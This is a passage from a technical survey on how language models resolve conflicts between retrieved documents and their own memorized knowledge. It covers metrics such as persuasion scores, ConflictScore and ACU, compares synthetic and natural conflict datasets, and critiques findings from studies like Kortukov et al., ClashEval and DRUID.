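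To save computation, they used only the probabilities of the next token, which can't distinguish two answers that begin with the same token, as "New York" and "New Amsterdam" might. Marjanović and colleagues made the same criticism, so their coherent persuasion score compares whole sampled answers. This limitation matters even more for natural conflicts, because a response such as "The passages disagree" begins with a word that doesn't indicate either side.

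A persuasion score doesn't show which answer gained, either. In the monks example, a passage that raised "three" from 90% to 100% would score 0.11 nats, although it only confirmed what the model already believed. In *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) add a direction by having the researcher choose a target answer. The simplest version of their targeted persuasion score is the change in the target's probability. With "two" as the target, the passage about two monks scores +0.3 and the confirming passage scores −0.1. Another version considers how far apart the answers are, so moving a film rating from 3 to 7 counts for more than moving it from 3 to 4.

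They used this version to study one dissenting text among many. For each film, they gave Qwen2.5 models nine positive reviews and one negative review, all written by ChatGPT, and placed the negative one in each of the ten positions. The negative review had the most influence at the beginning or end. The models' actual ratings didn't show this pattern, so someone reading only the ratings would probably miss it. Such effects are more useful for explaining how a model combines sources than for judging its answers.

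The targeted score doesn't need an original answer, so researchers could apply it to each side of a natural conflict. But it requires a list of possible answers, which is impractical for free text, so Nguyen and colleagues suggest grouping responses by meaning. If one group were "reports the disagreement", the score could measure how much a second passage makes that response more likely.

### ConflictScore

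In June 2026, Liu and colleagues introduced ConflictScore, which evaluates what a response claims and doesn't require a gold answer. It has three steps:

1. A language model splits the response into short factual claims.
2. It compares every claim with every document and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it.
3. A program combines the labels into two scores.

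ConflictScore-Count is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts. ConflictScore-Ratio is the average, over all claims, of

contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

Lower is better for both the count score and the ratio score. In the paper's example, four of a response's six claims have evidence on both sides, which gives a count score of 0.67, and the ratio score is 0.38. An older metric, FActScore, would give the same response a perfect score because at least one document supports every claim.

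A document that supports only part of a claim still counts as supporting it, so a careful response can score well. If a claim recommends vaccination for most people but mentions exceptions for severe allergies, documents about the general advice and documents about allergies each support part of it. An unqualified claim that everyone should get vaccinated would have evidence for and against it.

Both scores depend on how the splitter model divides a response into claims. Suppose model Y answers that one passage gives three monks and another gives two. If the splitter keeps this as a single claim, each passage supports part of it and neither contradicts it, so both scores are 0. If the splitter turns it into "three monks know the recipe" and "two monks know the recipe", each passage supports one claim and contradicts the other. The count score is then 1 and the ratio score 0.5, the same scores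 model X gets for answering "three". Across the 60 questions, Y's average count score could be from 0.17 to 1, depending on the splitter, while X's would be 1.

ConflictScore is also better at detecting overconfident claims than missing ones. A report on Chartreuse that never mentioned the number of monks could score 0, because it would make no claim that the passages dispute. Conflict recall, which Nachshoni and colleagues use for NatConfQA, would penalize that omission.

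When GPT-5.4 Mini wrote reports from conflicting web pages with a plain prompt, its count score was 0.51 and its ratio score was 0.15. Dividing the ratio score by the count score suggests that, for a typical disputed claim, at most about 28% of the relevant pages disagreed, so the model apparently tended to state what most of its sources supported. Leaving out a minority view is less serious than choosing arbitrarily between two equally supported sides, but the count score alone does not distinguish between them.

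To test the labelling, Liu and colleagues assembled ConflictBench from existing datasets. It has 2,293 claims with documents, and 1,280 of the claims have evidence on both sides. Gemini 3.5 Flash found 90.1% of these conflicts and correctly reported no conflict for 97.7% of the other claims. But half of the 1,280 conflicts are synthetic, and most of the claims without a conflict were easy because the researchers paired one supporting document with two random documents about other questions. Only the 79 conflict-free claims from ConflictingQA came with real pages about the same question. Gemini reported a false conflict for 16% of these, compared with about 1% of the other conflict-free claims, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 29% of the 79. False conflict rates on real search results are likely to be closer to these figures.

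The scores can also serve as feedback. Models answered TruthfulQA questions using ten Google results, then answered again after seeing which of their claims had conflicting evidence. The accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, although a prompt that only encouraged attention to the evidence reached 86.8%. The three other models gained between 1.0 and 2.4 points. On questions where ConflictScore had found a conflict, Gemini corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. Each question has one correct option, so the experiment shows that information about conflicts can help a model choose an answer, but not whether the model would tell a user about the conflict.

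### What each dataset can answer

A dataset's texts and gold rule largely determine which scores make sense for it. Datasets also vary widely in size and origin. *CoVer* (2026), which tests a system for verifying claims, uses two synthetic datasets, ConflictBank and ECON, as well as CONFACT, which collects claims with opposing evidence on the web. ConflictBank has 553,117 question-answer pairs based on Wikidata and covers misinformation, changes over time and differences in meaning. ECON has 4,995 items and adds invented alternative answers to questions from existing datasets. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey, describes WhoQA, which, much like AmbigDocs, asks about a property shared by people or things with the same name.

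*Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026), the newest natural collection, draws its questions from a graph of relations extracted from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. It uses pairs, such as a compound and a gene, that have both positive and negative relations, with at least two papers on each side. This produced 107,854 questions with abstracts, of which people reviewed 3,602 for the benchmark. The collection is far larger than WikiContradict, but its opposite findings don't necessarily contradict each other, because a compound may raise a gene's activity in one tissue and lower it in another.

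The table compares the main datasets using the three questions about naturalness.

| Dataset | Did someone really ask? | Did someone publish the text? | Was the disagreement there already? | Gold rule | Score | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped names, Longpre and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Follow the passage | Memorization ratio | Does a model repeat a learned name or adopt a new one? |
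| ConflictQA, Xie and colleagues | No | No | Only if the model's memory was wrong | None | Memorization ratio | Does a model keep its answer after a fluent counter-argument? |
| DynamicQA, Marjanović and colleagues | No | Partly | Only for disputable facts | The passage's answer | Share persuaded, coherent persuasion | Which kinds of fact can a text change? |
| RAMDocs, Wang and colleagues | No | Partly | Partly | All true answers and no false ones | Share fully correct | Can a model tell namesakes from errors? |
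| AmbigDocs | No | Yes | Yes, but the answers are compatible | Every answer with the right name | Share complete | Does a model keep namesakes apart? |
| WikiContradict, Hou and colleagues | No | Yes, with small edits | Yes | Both answers, no preference | Share correct | Does a model report a contradiction? |
| QACC | Yes | Yes | Yes | One answer | Exact match, F1 | Does a model choose the answer an annotator chose? |
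| ConflictingQA, Wan and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | None | Win rate | Which passages sway a model? |
| NatConfQA, Nachshoni and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | All answers and conflicting pairs | F1, conflict recall | Does a model locate the disagreement? |
| CONFLICTS, Cattan and colleagues | Some | Yes | In 40% of queries | Behaviour by cause | Share showing it | Does the response suit the cause? |
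| *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* | No | Yes | Yes | Reviewed label for the evidence | Three separate tasks | Do abstracts agree about a relation? |

Only QACC has "yes" in all three naturalness columns. It accepts a single answer, so it can't measure whether a model reports the disagreement. The datasets that do measure this mostly use questions that annotators or models wrote after seeing the evidence.

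### The dataset behind *ConflictRAG*

Similar names can lead readers to mistake a synthetic result for a natural one. *ConflictRAG*, the May 2026 system that passes uncertain cases from a small classifier to a language model, reports results on three datasets. GPT-4o inserted the conflicts in one of them, NQ-Conflict. The paper calls the other two, "ConflictQA" and AmbigQA, "naturally occurring" and bases its main conclusions on them.

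Their ConflictQA is the synthetic dataset by Xie and colleagues. They cite that paper, and their description of question-answer pairs in which parametric knowledge conflicts with counter-evidence also fits it. The word "natural" would have fitted ConflictingQA, which Wan and colleagues built from real web pages. The other ConflictQA, by Zhao and colleagues, is also partly machine-written.

*ConflictRAG* answered 68.9% of the ConflictQA questions correctly, 5.8 points more than the best competing method, and led by 6.1 points on NQ-Conflict and 5.3 on AmbigQA. The conflicts in ConflictQA and NQ-Conflict are synthetic, and AmbigQA consists of ambiguous questions whose answers are often compatible, so none of these gains shows how well the system handles real contradictions.

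GPT-4o mini, the main model in *ConflictRAG*, was also not one of the eight models for which Xie and colleagues built versions of ConflictQA. Unless *ConflictRAG* rebuilt the dataset, some of its counter-evidence may agree with what GPT-4o mini remembers. When memory and retrieved text do disagree, the system follows the text, which on this dataset is the wrong choice whenever the remembered answer was correct.

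## Testing reliance on memory with real documents

The memorization ratio is easier to apply to real text when a model gets a single, correct document. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024), Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues measured how often a model in this situation keeps a wrong answer despite a document that corrects it.

### Wrong answers and correct documents

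The researchers used six existing question-answering datasets in which every question comes with a document containing the correct answer. The procedure has three stages:

1. A model answers each question closed-book.
2. The researchers discard the questions it got right, and those on which the document doesn't contradict its wrong answer, for example because the answer was only too broad.
3. The model answers the remaining questions again, this time with the document.

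Llama 2 7B answered 5,617 of 12,836 questions from Natural Questions correctly from memory. Of its other 7,219 answers, 6,916 contradicted the document. When given the document, a model can keep its remembered answer, switch to the correct one or switch to a different wrong one. The table shows the percentage of answers that two of the models kept or corrected. The paper doesn't report memorization ratios, so the ratio columns are calculated from its percentages, with the document's answer in place of the substitute.

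| Dataset | Llama 2 7B: kept | Corrected | Ratio | Mixtral 8x7B: kept | Corrected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.4 | 79.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 76.9 | 2.2 |
| SQuAD | 0.4 | 90.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 88.9 | 0.1 |
| NewsQA | 0.8 | 72.0 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 72.7 | 0.7 |
| TriviaQA | 3.4 | 79.3 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 74.3 | 7.7 |
| SearchQA | 2.2 | 61.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 69.5 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA | 1.3 | 79.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 82.3 | 1.4 |

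For Llama 2 7B on Natural Questions, for example, the ratio is 1.4 / (1.4 + 79.6), or about 1.7%. The highest ratio in the table is Mixtral's on TriviaQA, at 6.2 / (6.2 + 74.3), or about 7.7%. Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral kept the remembered answer in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, whereas Longpre and colleagues reported up to 20% on Natural Questions and up to 75% on NewsQA.

GPT-3.5, which the researchers tested separately, kept 12.0% of its answers on TriviaQA, a ratio of about 15%. This may overstate its reliance on memory, because it had missed only 838 of the 7,785 questions, and the fewer real mistakes a model makes, the larger the share of its apparent mistakes that come from faulty labels.

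Faulty labels occur in these datasets. In the table's conditions, between 9% and 36% of answers were scored as neither the remembered answer nor the correct one. The researchers read 100 of these from Mixtral on Natural Questions and found that 42 were wrong only in format. Another 23 were correct, including 13 that had been scored as incorrect because the dataset's own answer was wrong.

Deciding which remembered answers are wrong also takes care. Under exact match, a model that answered "3" from memory where the dataset has "three" would be counted as wrong, and then as keeping its wrong answer after reading the document. The researchers therefore used a small model trained to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. With exact match and no filtering, 7.3% of answers on Natural Questions were kept and 39.3% were corrected, a ratio of 15.7%. They attribute this test to Llama 2 7B,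 although the changes they list fit their results for Mistral 7B. For either model, using exact match and skipping the filtering made the ratio at least nine times as high.

The prompt may have kept the ratios low. For each dataset, the researchers chose the wording that gave the most accurate answers with the document. For four datasets, the chosen prompt included an instruction to answer "by extracting information directly from the context". The prompts for TriviaQA and SearchQA were less strict, and Llama 2, Mixtral and GPT-3.5 kept their remembered answers most often on these two. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the prompt is only one possible reason.

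### When the document mentions the wrong answer

One question is who the main performer was at that year's Super Bowl halftime show. The model's answer from memory was Beyoncé. According to the document, Coldplay headlined, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as special guests, but the model still answered Beyoncé when given the document.

Kortukov and colleagues use the term "parametric bias" for a model's greater tendency to keep a wrong remembered answer when that answer also appears in the document. On Natural Questions, Llama 2 7B was 8.8 percentage points more likely to keep its wrong answer when the document mentioned it. Based on the sizes of the two groups, the rates were about 9.4% with the mention and 0.6% without it. The difference was statistically significant for all three main models on all six datasets.

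This correlation doesn't prove that memory is responsible. A model that remembered nothing about the show might also pick Beyoncé by misreading that paragraph. The researchers therefore ran two experiments. In one, they masked the remembered answer wherever it appeared in the document by replacing its first token with a space. In the other, they inserted the answer after the document, following the words "Unrelated text:". The table gives the percentage of remembered answers that each model kept.

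| Dataset | Llama 2 7B: unchanged | Masked | Inserted | Mixtral 8x7B: unchanged | Masked | Inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.4 | 0.7 | 12.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 8.4 |
| SQuAD | 0.4 | 0.2 | 12.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| NewsQA | 0.8 | 0.5 | 7.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| TriviaQA | 3.4 | 2.9 | 11.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 16.1 |
| SearchQA | 2.2 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| HotpotQA | 1.3 | 0.5 | 7.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 4.3 |

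Masking roughly halved the share on several datasets but barely increased the number of correct answers. On Natural Questions, Llama 2's correct answers fell from 79.6% to 79.3%. The models mostly replaced one wrong answer with another, so the researchers suspect that the models also had trouble reading the document.

Insertion had a much larger effect. On SQuAD, it cut Llama 2's correct answers from 90.3% to 77.3%. But the experiment needed a control that inserted a wrong answer the model had not remembered. If "Unrelated text: Bruno Mars" led the model to answer Bruno Mars just as often, the cause would be the inserted words, not memory.

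Parametric bias can't arise in the 2021 procedure, because Longpre and colleagues replaced every mention of the original answer. In real documents, it could be common. In a check of web pages that answer questions about changing facts, between 23% and 34% contained the model's remembered answer, depending on the model. A page about a country's president, for example, normally names former presidents too.

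When a model's remembered answer also appears in the document, a model that gives it may have picked the wrong name from the text rather than relied on memory. By the figures above, about 60% of the answers that Llama 2 kept on Natural Questions were also in the document, so even its ratio of 1.7% may overstate its reliance on memory.

### Do synthetic conflicts exaggerate reliance on memory?

Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models ignoring retrieved documents is not a significant practical problem. Their 2024 experiment differs from the 2021 experiment by Longpre and colleagues in more than its documents, so comparing the two doesn't establish that synthetic conflicts had exaggerated the problem. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5, while the later models were larger and followed instructions. In 2021 the original answers were also normally correct and the altered texts false, whereas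 in 2024 the remembered answers were wrong and the texts true. A model that can even partly distinguish true claims from false ones should keep its answer more often in the 2021 experiment, whether the text is real or synthetic.

Wrong memories are probably also weaker, since some will be guesses that a model made only because it was asked. Xie and colleagues dropped answers that a model abandoned after reading its own supporting paragraph, but the 2024 procedure has no such check.

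An experiment with four conditions would help to separate these causes:

| | Real document | Made document |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory right** | A page whose author made a mistake | A passage with the correct answer swapped for a false one |
| **Memory wrong** | A page with the correct answer | A machine-written passage with the correct answer |

The 2021 experiment is in the top right cell and the 2024 one is in the bottom left, so they differ in both factors. Comparing two cells in the same row would show the effect of using a synthetic document, and comparing two in the same column would show the effect of the memory being right. For instance, if the ratio were 30% in both top cells and 3% in both bottom ones, synthetic documents would not be inflating the ratio.

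Cases where the model remembers the correct answer but a real document gives a wrong one are the hardest to find. CONFLICTS, for example, has only five cases of misinformation.

Two studies have each tested a set of models on both right and wrong memories. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked 1,294 questions about matters such as drug dosages and Olympic records, and gave each model the source document either intact or with the answer changed, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly. In *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) opposed right memories with false passages written by ChatGPT, and wrong memories with correct evidence, apparently from Wikipedia. The table shows memorization ratios in percent. The *ClashEval* ratios are calculated from its published shares, and those from Jin and colleagues are for Natural Questions.

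| Study | Model | Right memory, false text | Wrong memory, true text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Claude Opus | 65.1 | 4.5 |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 35.0 | 4.3 |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 27.5 | 6.3 |
| Jin and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| Jin and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | 8.5 | 17.5 |
| Jin and colleagues | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 18.1 | 50.7 |

In *ClashEval*, the gap between the columns is as wide as the gap between many of the 2021 and 2024 results, although the columns share the same models, prompts and most of the text. A gap this wide can therefore arise without a difference in models. *ClashEval* also shows that a high ratio can be misleading, because Claude Opus was the most accurate of the six models tested.

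Part of the gap comes from how implausible the changes were. Without a document, GPT-4o answered that Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a congressional committee in 1975. It changed its answer when a document gave 1965 but not when one gave 2053. Models were also less likely to follow the document when they were more confident in their original answer, by 1 to 4.5 points for every 10-point rise in that answer's probability, depending on the subject.

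The correct year for Thompson was 1976, so the model's memory and both documents were wrong. Such cases are useful because they pair a wrong memory with a false text, whereas a wrong memory otherwise always occurs with a true one. Wu and colleagues left them out of their main comparison, which covers only cases where either the memory or the document is right.

Jin and colleagues found the reverse for ChatGPT, which kept wrong memories far more often than right ones. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little competence overestimate their ability. A simpler explanation is that many of the "wrong" memories were right. ChatGPT's closed-book answers matched the reference exactly only 25.8% of the time, but they contained 59.8% of its words on average, as we would expect from correct answers written in full sentences. If exact match decided which memories were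 wrong, many of those memories would have agreed with the correct document and needed no change. A similar problem could explain why the ratio for Llama 2 7B was 12.9%, compared with 1.7% in the 2024 study on the same dataset.

Both studies leave out the remaining two cells. Xie and colleagues have data for both cells with synthetic documents, but they published only a combined ratio, which was 2.6% for Llama 2 7B on PopQA. That is within the range of 0.4% to 4.1% for the same model with real documents, which counts somewhat against the idea that synthetic text in itself makes models rely on memory. However, Llama 2 had answered 75.9% of the PopQA questions incorrectly, so most of these memories were probably wrong too. Ma and colleagues also have conflicts with both right and wrong memories, but they use them for training and don't compare the two.

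Newer models follow even crude synthetic text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put a single false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", before each of 450 questions from PopQA. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. For the best-known third of the subjects, where the models' memories should be strongest, four of the five models tested still followed it at least 94% of the time, while Llama 4 Maverick did so 72.0% of the time.

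When models stated their own answer before receiving the false sentence from a "new source", the rate at which they followed it fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. In this setup, all five models were less likely to follow the false sentence on well-known subjects, which supports the idea that strong memories are harder to override. The prompt's wording mattered even more. Models asked to use their own knowledge followed the false sentence only 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

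Models may rely less on memory when given machine-written text than when given real documents. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) reports that models given both a generated passage and a retrieved one tend to favour the generated one, even when people had labelled the retrieved passage as containing the answer. But that experiment compares two texts, and a preference between texts may not carry over to a choice between a text and memory.

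Tests that swap names therefore appear to overstate how often a model will keep a wrong answer when a good document corrects it. The likely reasons are that the memorized answers were correct and many of the altered passages were implausible, not that the passages were made for a test. Models would probably reject real documents more often if those documents contradicted well-learned facts.

### Agents that stand by a wrong answer

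In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) added the missing check for firm belief. They tested agents, models that can search the web and use other tools over many steps. The questions came from three existing benchmarks: GAIA (tasks for a general assistant), MoNaCo (questions that require combining many documents) and BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find online).

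A model first answers each question closed-book, without tools. The researchers then show the model its answer and ask whether it stands by it. A question enters the conflict set only if the model gave a definite answer, stood by it and was wrong. The control set contains questions on which the model was confidently right or had no firm answer.

Without the second step, over a thousand of GPT-5's guesses on BrowseComp would have counted as conflicts with memory. GPT-5 answered 1,223 of the 1,266 questions, and 1,179 of its answers differed from the reference. But it confirmed only 58 of its answers, 51 of which were wrong. On MoNaCo, by contrast, it confirmed 569 of 689 answers. The wrong answers in the 2024 study may therefore include many that the models would not have confirmed, though the proportion could differ greatly between datasets.

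The table gives each agent's accuracy in percent on the conflict set, followed by the control set.

| Agent's model | GAIA | MoNaCo | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B | 16.1 / 26.5 | 30.2 / 29.0 | 8.3 / 7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.8 / 56.0 | 8.3 / 14.0 | 55.2 / 44.0 |
| GPT-5 | 51.0 / 65.4 | 30.1 / 50.2 | 29.4 / 28.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.6 / 31.9 | 26.9 / 42.4 | 14.0 / 3.0 |
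| Qwen3.5-27B | 53.8 / 46.5 | 34.1 / 40.0 | 6.7 / 1.1 |

If agents had trouble overriding firm wrong memories, they should do worse on the conflict questions than on the control questions. They did significantly worse in three of the 15 comparisons and significantly better in another three. Both results are weak evidence about memory because the two sets contain different questions. For example, GPT-5 had already answered 308 of its 433 MoNaCo control questions correctly without any tools, which could easily account for its 20-point gap.

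BrowseComp offers a better comparison, because the models already knew the answers to almost none of its control questions. All five agents were at least as accurate on its conflict questions as on its control questions. This is compatible with the 2024 finding that models readily give up wrong answers, but it doesn't confirm it, because an agent that never finds the contradicting document has no conflict to resolve. The researchers also had a judge label whether each final answer followed the remembered one, but the paper doesn't report how often it did, so there is no memorization ratio to compare.

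Sun and colleagues focused more on whether agents acknowledge a conflict. They used a GPT-5 judge to check whether wrong final answers mentioned a specific disagreement or alternative. On MoNaCo's conflict questions, only 1.6% of GPT-5's wrong answers did. When they added an instruction to acknowledge conflicts and remaining doubts, that share rose to 60.7%, but accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%.

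The instruction didn't help everywhere. On BrowseComp, the agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best at recognizing conflicts and gaps in its evidence while it worked. But without the instruction, none of its about 50 wrong final answers mentioned a conflict or gap, and with it only 3.9% did.

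## How synthetic texts differ from retrieved ones, and what this means for interpretability

How a model uses a text may depend on how the text is written as well as on whether it contradicts the model's memory. Retrieved pages are often long, cautious or only partly about the question, while synthetic texts usually state their answer outright. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) compares the two kinds of text using DRUID, a dataset of claims and retrieved evidence. The differences matter for interpretability because researchers have mostly used very simple synthetic prompts to find the components that affect whether a model relies on its memory or the text.

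### Claims and evidence from the web

Most of DRUID's 1,329 claims come from fact-checking sites such as PolitiFact, and 224 concern territorial disputes. The researchers searched Google and Bing for each claim, split the pages into short chunks and used a ranking model to select the most relevant chunks. Each claim has up to five pieces of evidence, each at most 300 words long, usually including the fact-checkers' own summary. This produced 5,490 claim-evidence pairs.

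Two crowd workers judged the stance of each piece of evidence. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.71 overall but only 0.50 for claims from FactCheckNI, a Northern Irish site. According to the labels, 909 pieces support their claim, 1,760 refute it, 2,730 (half of the total) are relevant but unclear or insufficient, and 91 are irrelevant. Neither CounterFact nor Xie and colleagues' ConflictQA has a category for unclear or insufficient evidence, because their makers assume that every text settles the question.

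In DRUID, 451 claims (about a third) have both supporting and refuting evidence, so inter-context conflicts are common. However, fact-checkers choose claims that people already dispute.

To compare the datasets, Hagström and colleagues turned CounterFact and ConflictQA into claims with evidence too. For example, they paired the false CounterFact claim "Geoffrey Hinton is employed by BBC" with an identical sentence as supporting evidence and with "Geoffrey Hinton is employed by Google" as refuting evidence.

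| Average or share | CounterFact | ConflictQA, Xie and colleagues | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of evidence in characters | 45 | 570 | 745 |
| Evidence repeats the claim word for word | 50% | 5.6% | 4.6% |
| Evidence contains a hedging word | 0.1% | 15.3% | 36.5% |
| Evidence refers to an outside source | 0% | 27.4% | 40.6% |
| Perplexity for Llama 3.1 8B | 172.9 | 7.6 | 16.1 |

DRUID has a low rate of repetition partly because the researchers filtered out sentences that merely restated the claim, which the ranking model kept selecting. An ordinary search system would probably pass more of these sentences to the language model.

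Perplexity measures how hard a model finds it to predict a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token))

The sum runs over the N tokens of the text, and p is the probability the model gave each one after reading those before it. A perplexity of 16 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. False statements may not be the only cause of CounterFact's high perplexity. A nine-word sentence gives a model little context for its predictions, and the standard deviation of 538 suggests some extreme cases raise the average.

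Language models wrote most of ConflictQA's texts (some come from Wikipedia), which is presumably why they are easier to predict than DRUID's retrieved texts. The other synthetic dataset's texts are harder to predict than DRUID's, so a correction that brings one synthetic dataset closer to retrieved text could move the other further away.

### Are conflicts with memory rare?

Hagström and colleagues conclude that conflicts between retrieved text and a model's memory are rare, and one of them, Augenstein, repeated this in 2026. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each claim was true, without showing it any evidence, and counted a conflict if the evidence took the opposite stance to its answer. Their main text compares conflict rates of 97.41% for CounterFact, 71.16% for ConflictQA and 58.09% for DRUID. But the CounterFact and DRUID rates cover only supporting evidence, while the ConflictQA rate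 covers only refuting evidence. The table includes the missing rates, with totals calculated from the published counts.

| Dataset | Conflicts among supporting evidence | Among refuting evidence | Among all evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 97.41% | 2.59% | 50% |
| ConflictQA, Xie and colleagues | 28.83% | 71.16% | 50% |
| DRUID | 58.09% | 7.10% | 12% |

Conflicts are not rare at 58%, but that rate covers only 909 pieces of evidence. Across all of DRUID, 653 of 5,490 pieces (12%) contradicted Llama's answer, and the rate is 24% among pieces with a clear stance. Both rates are well below the 50% in the synthetic data, so conflicts are less common in DRUID. But the synthetic rate is 50% by design, because each claim comes with one text supporting it and one opposing it, and one of them contradicts whichever answer the model gives.

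Even a 12% conflict rate could affect many users. Each claim has up to five pieces of evidence, so the 653 conflicts involve at least 131 of the 1,329 claims and could involve nearly half.

Some of the conflicts may also have little to do with memory. Before seeing any evidence, Llama answered "False" for 80% of the DRUID pairs with a clear stance, so it may tend to reject claims that sound like rumours. True-or-false questions can also be a poor test of what a model remembers. Pythia 6.9B called about 60% of CounterFact's false claims true, yet *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) found that it completes 91% of CounterFact's original sentences correctly.

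### The ACU score

To measure how far evidence moves a model in the right direction, Hagström and colleagues introduced the accumulated context usage (ACU) score. The model gives probabilities to "True", "False" and "None" (not enough information), first without the evidence and then with it. If P is the first probability of an answer and P′ the second, the scaled change is

Δ = (P′ − P) / (1 − P) if the probability rises, and Δ = (P′ − P) / P if it falls

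This divides each change by the largest change possible in that direction. ACU is the average of the three values of Δ, with the sign reversed for answers that the evidence should make less likely. It runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a model reads evidence that supports a claim:

| Answer | Before | After | Δ | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.60 | 0.60 |
| None | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 / 0.2 = −0.50 | 0.50 |
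| False | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 / 0.3 = −0.67 | 0.67 |

The score is (0.60 + 0.50 + 0.67) / 3, or about 0.59. ACU can detect a shift even when the model's answer stays the same, which the memorization ratio cannot. It also shows whether the shift agrees with the text, unlike Du and colleagues' persuasion score. However, it can give a lot of weight to tiny probabilities. A fall in "None" from 0.02 to 0.01 would count as much as the fall from 0.2 to 0.1.

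The published tables add up the three values without averaging them, so the scores below are the published ones divided by three.

| Dataset | Llama: supporting | Llama: refuting | Pythia: supporting | Pythia: refuting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.06 | −0.10 |
| ConflictQA, Xie and colleagues | 0.55 | −0.07 | 0.58 | −0.22 |
| DRUID | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

On both synthetic datasets, the models used supporting evidence more than refuting evidence. Three of the four synthetic scores for refuting evidence are negative, meaning that the model moved away from what the text supports. Hagström and colleagues call this context repulsion. On DRUID, neither average is negative, and Llama used refuting evidence far more than supporting evidence. The researchers conclude that synthetic datasets exaggerate both the use of supporting evidence and context repulsion.

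### Why the synthetic scores look different

Some of the repulsion may come from wrong labels. People judged the stance of DRUID's evidence, but for the synthetic datasets the researchers inferred it from how the texts were made. One ConflictQA claim is that Canada's women's national field hockey team plays field hockey. The text labelled as refuting it says that the team "plays football as well", which is compatible with the claim. "None" is therefore a sensible answer, but it lowers the model's ACU score.

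Llama answered "None" for 4,149 of ConflictQA's 8,023 refuting texts, compared with once when it had no evidence. On CounterFact's refuting evidence, nearly all the answers that changed also became "None". The prompt may have encouraged this. One of its three worked examples pairs a claim about a Blackpink single from 2026 with evidence about an album from 2022, and gives "None" as the correct answer. A CounterFact pair such as "Honda SFX, produced by Airbus" and "Honda SFX, produced by Honda" looks rather similar to that example.

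Pythia's scores on ConflictQA instead reflect a tendency to answer "True" regardless of the evidence. It called the claim true 99% of the time after reading text that supported the claim and 97% of the time after reading text that refuted it. This explains both its high score for supporting evidence and its negative score for refuting evidence.

Repulsion also occurs in DRUID. Supporting evidence raised Llama's probability of "True" by an average of only 0.04 on the scaled measure, with a standard deviation of 0.39, so the probability must have fallen in many cases. For example, it fell from 0.67 to 0.26 for the claim that carbon dioxide levels are rising faster than at any time in the past 50,000 years, even though the evidence described the claim as accurate.

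Whether synthetic data inflate Llama's overall use of evidence also depends on the prompt. Hagström and colleagues tuned their prompts on 390 DRUID samples to maximize use of the evidence. With the tuned prompts, Llama's average ACU was 0.28 on DRUID, 0.25 on CounterFact and 0.24 on ConflictQA. With a plain prompt without examples, it was 0.11 on DRUID and 0.19 on each of the other two. The difference between supporting and refuting evidence is more informative, though the labels and prompts could account for part of that too.

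The researchers also looked for features of a text that predict how much a model uses it, but no single feature did so well on DRUID. The number of a claim's words that appear in the evidence was the best predictor for supporting texts in ConflictQA, but it mattered little for retrieved ones. Whether a text referred to an outside source also made little difference, as Wan and colleagues had found with their edited passages. Llama made less use of long refuting texts, and both models made more use of refuting evidence from fact-checking sites. Fact-checkers address the claim directly and often state a verdict, so several features probably work together in these texts. Weak correlations are also partly to be expected with real text, because people disagree about the labels and many features vary at once.

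### Finding a mechanism with simple prompts

Ortu and colleagues used their "Redefine" prompts, such as the one that credits Google with the iPhone, to locate the components that favour memory or text. They converted the model's internal state at each layer into scores for "Apple" and "Google", as if the model had to answer at that point. They then traced the scores to individual attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another.

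In GPT-2, a few attention heads largely determined the result, and all of them drew on the position of the word "Google". The heads that favoured the true answer mainly lowered the score of "Google" rather than raising that of "Apple". Multiplying the strength of a few connections to that position made the true answer much more likely.

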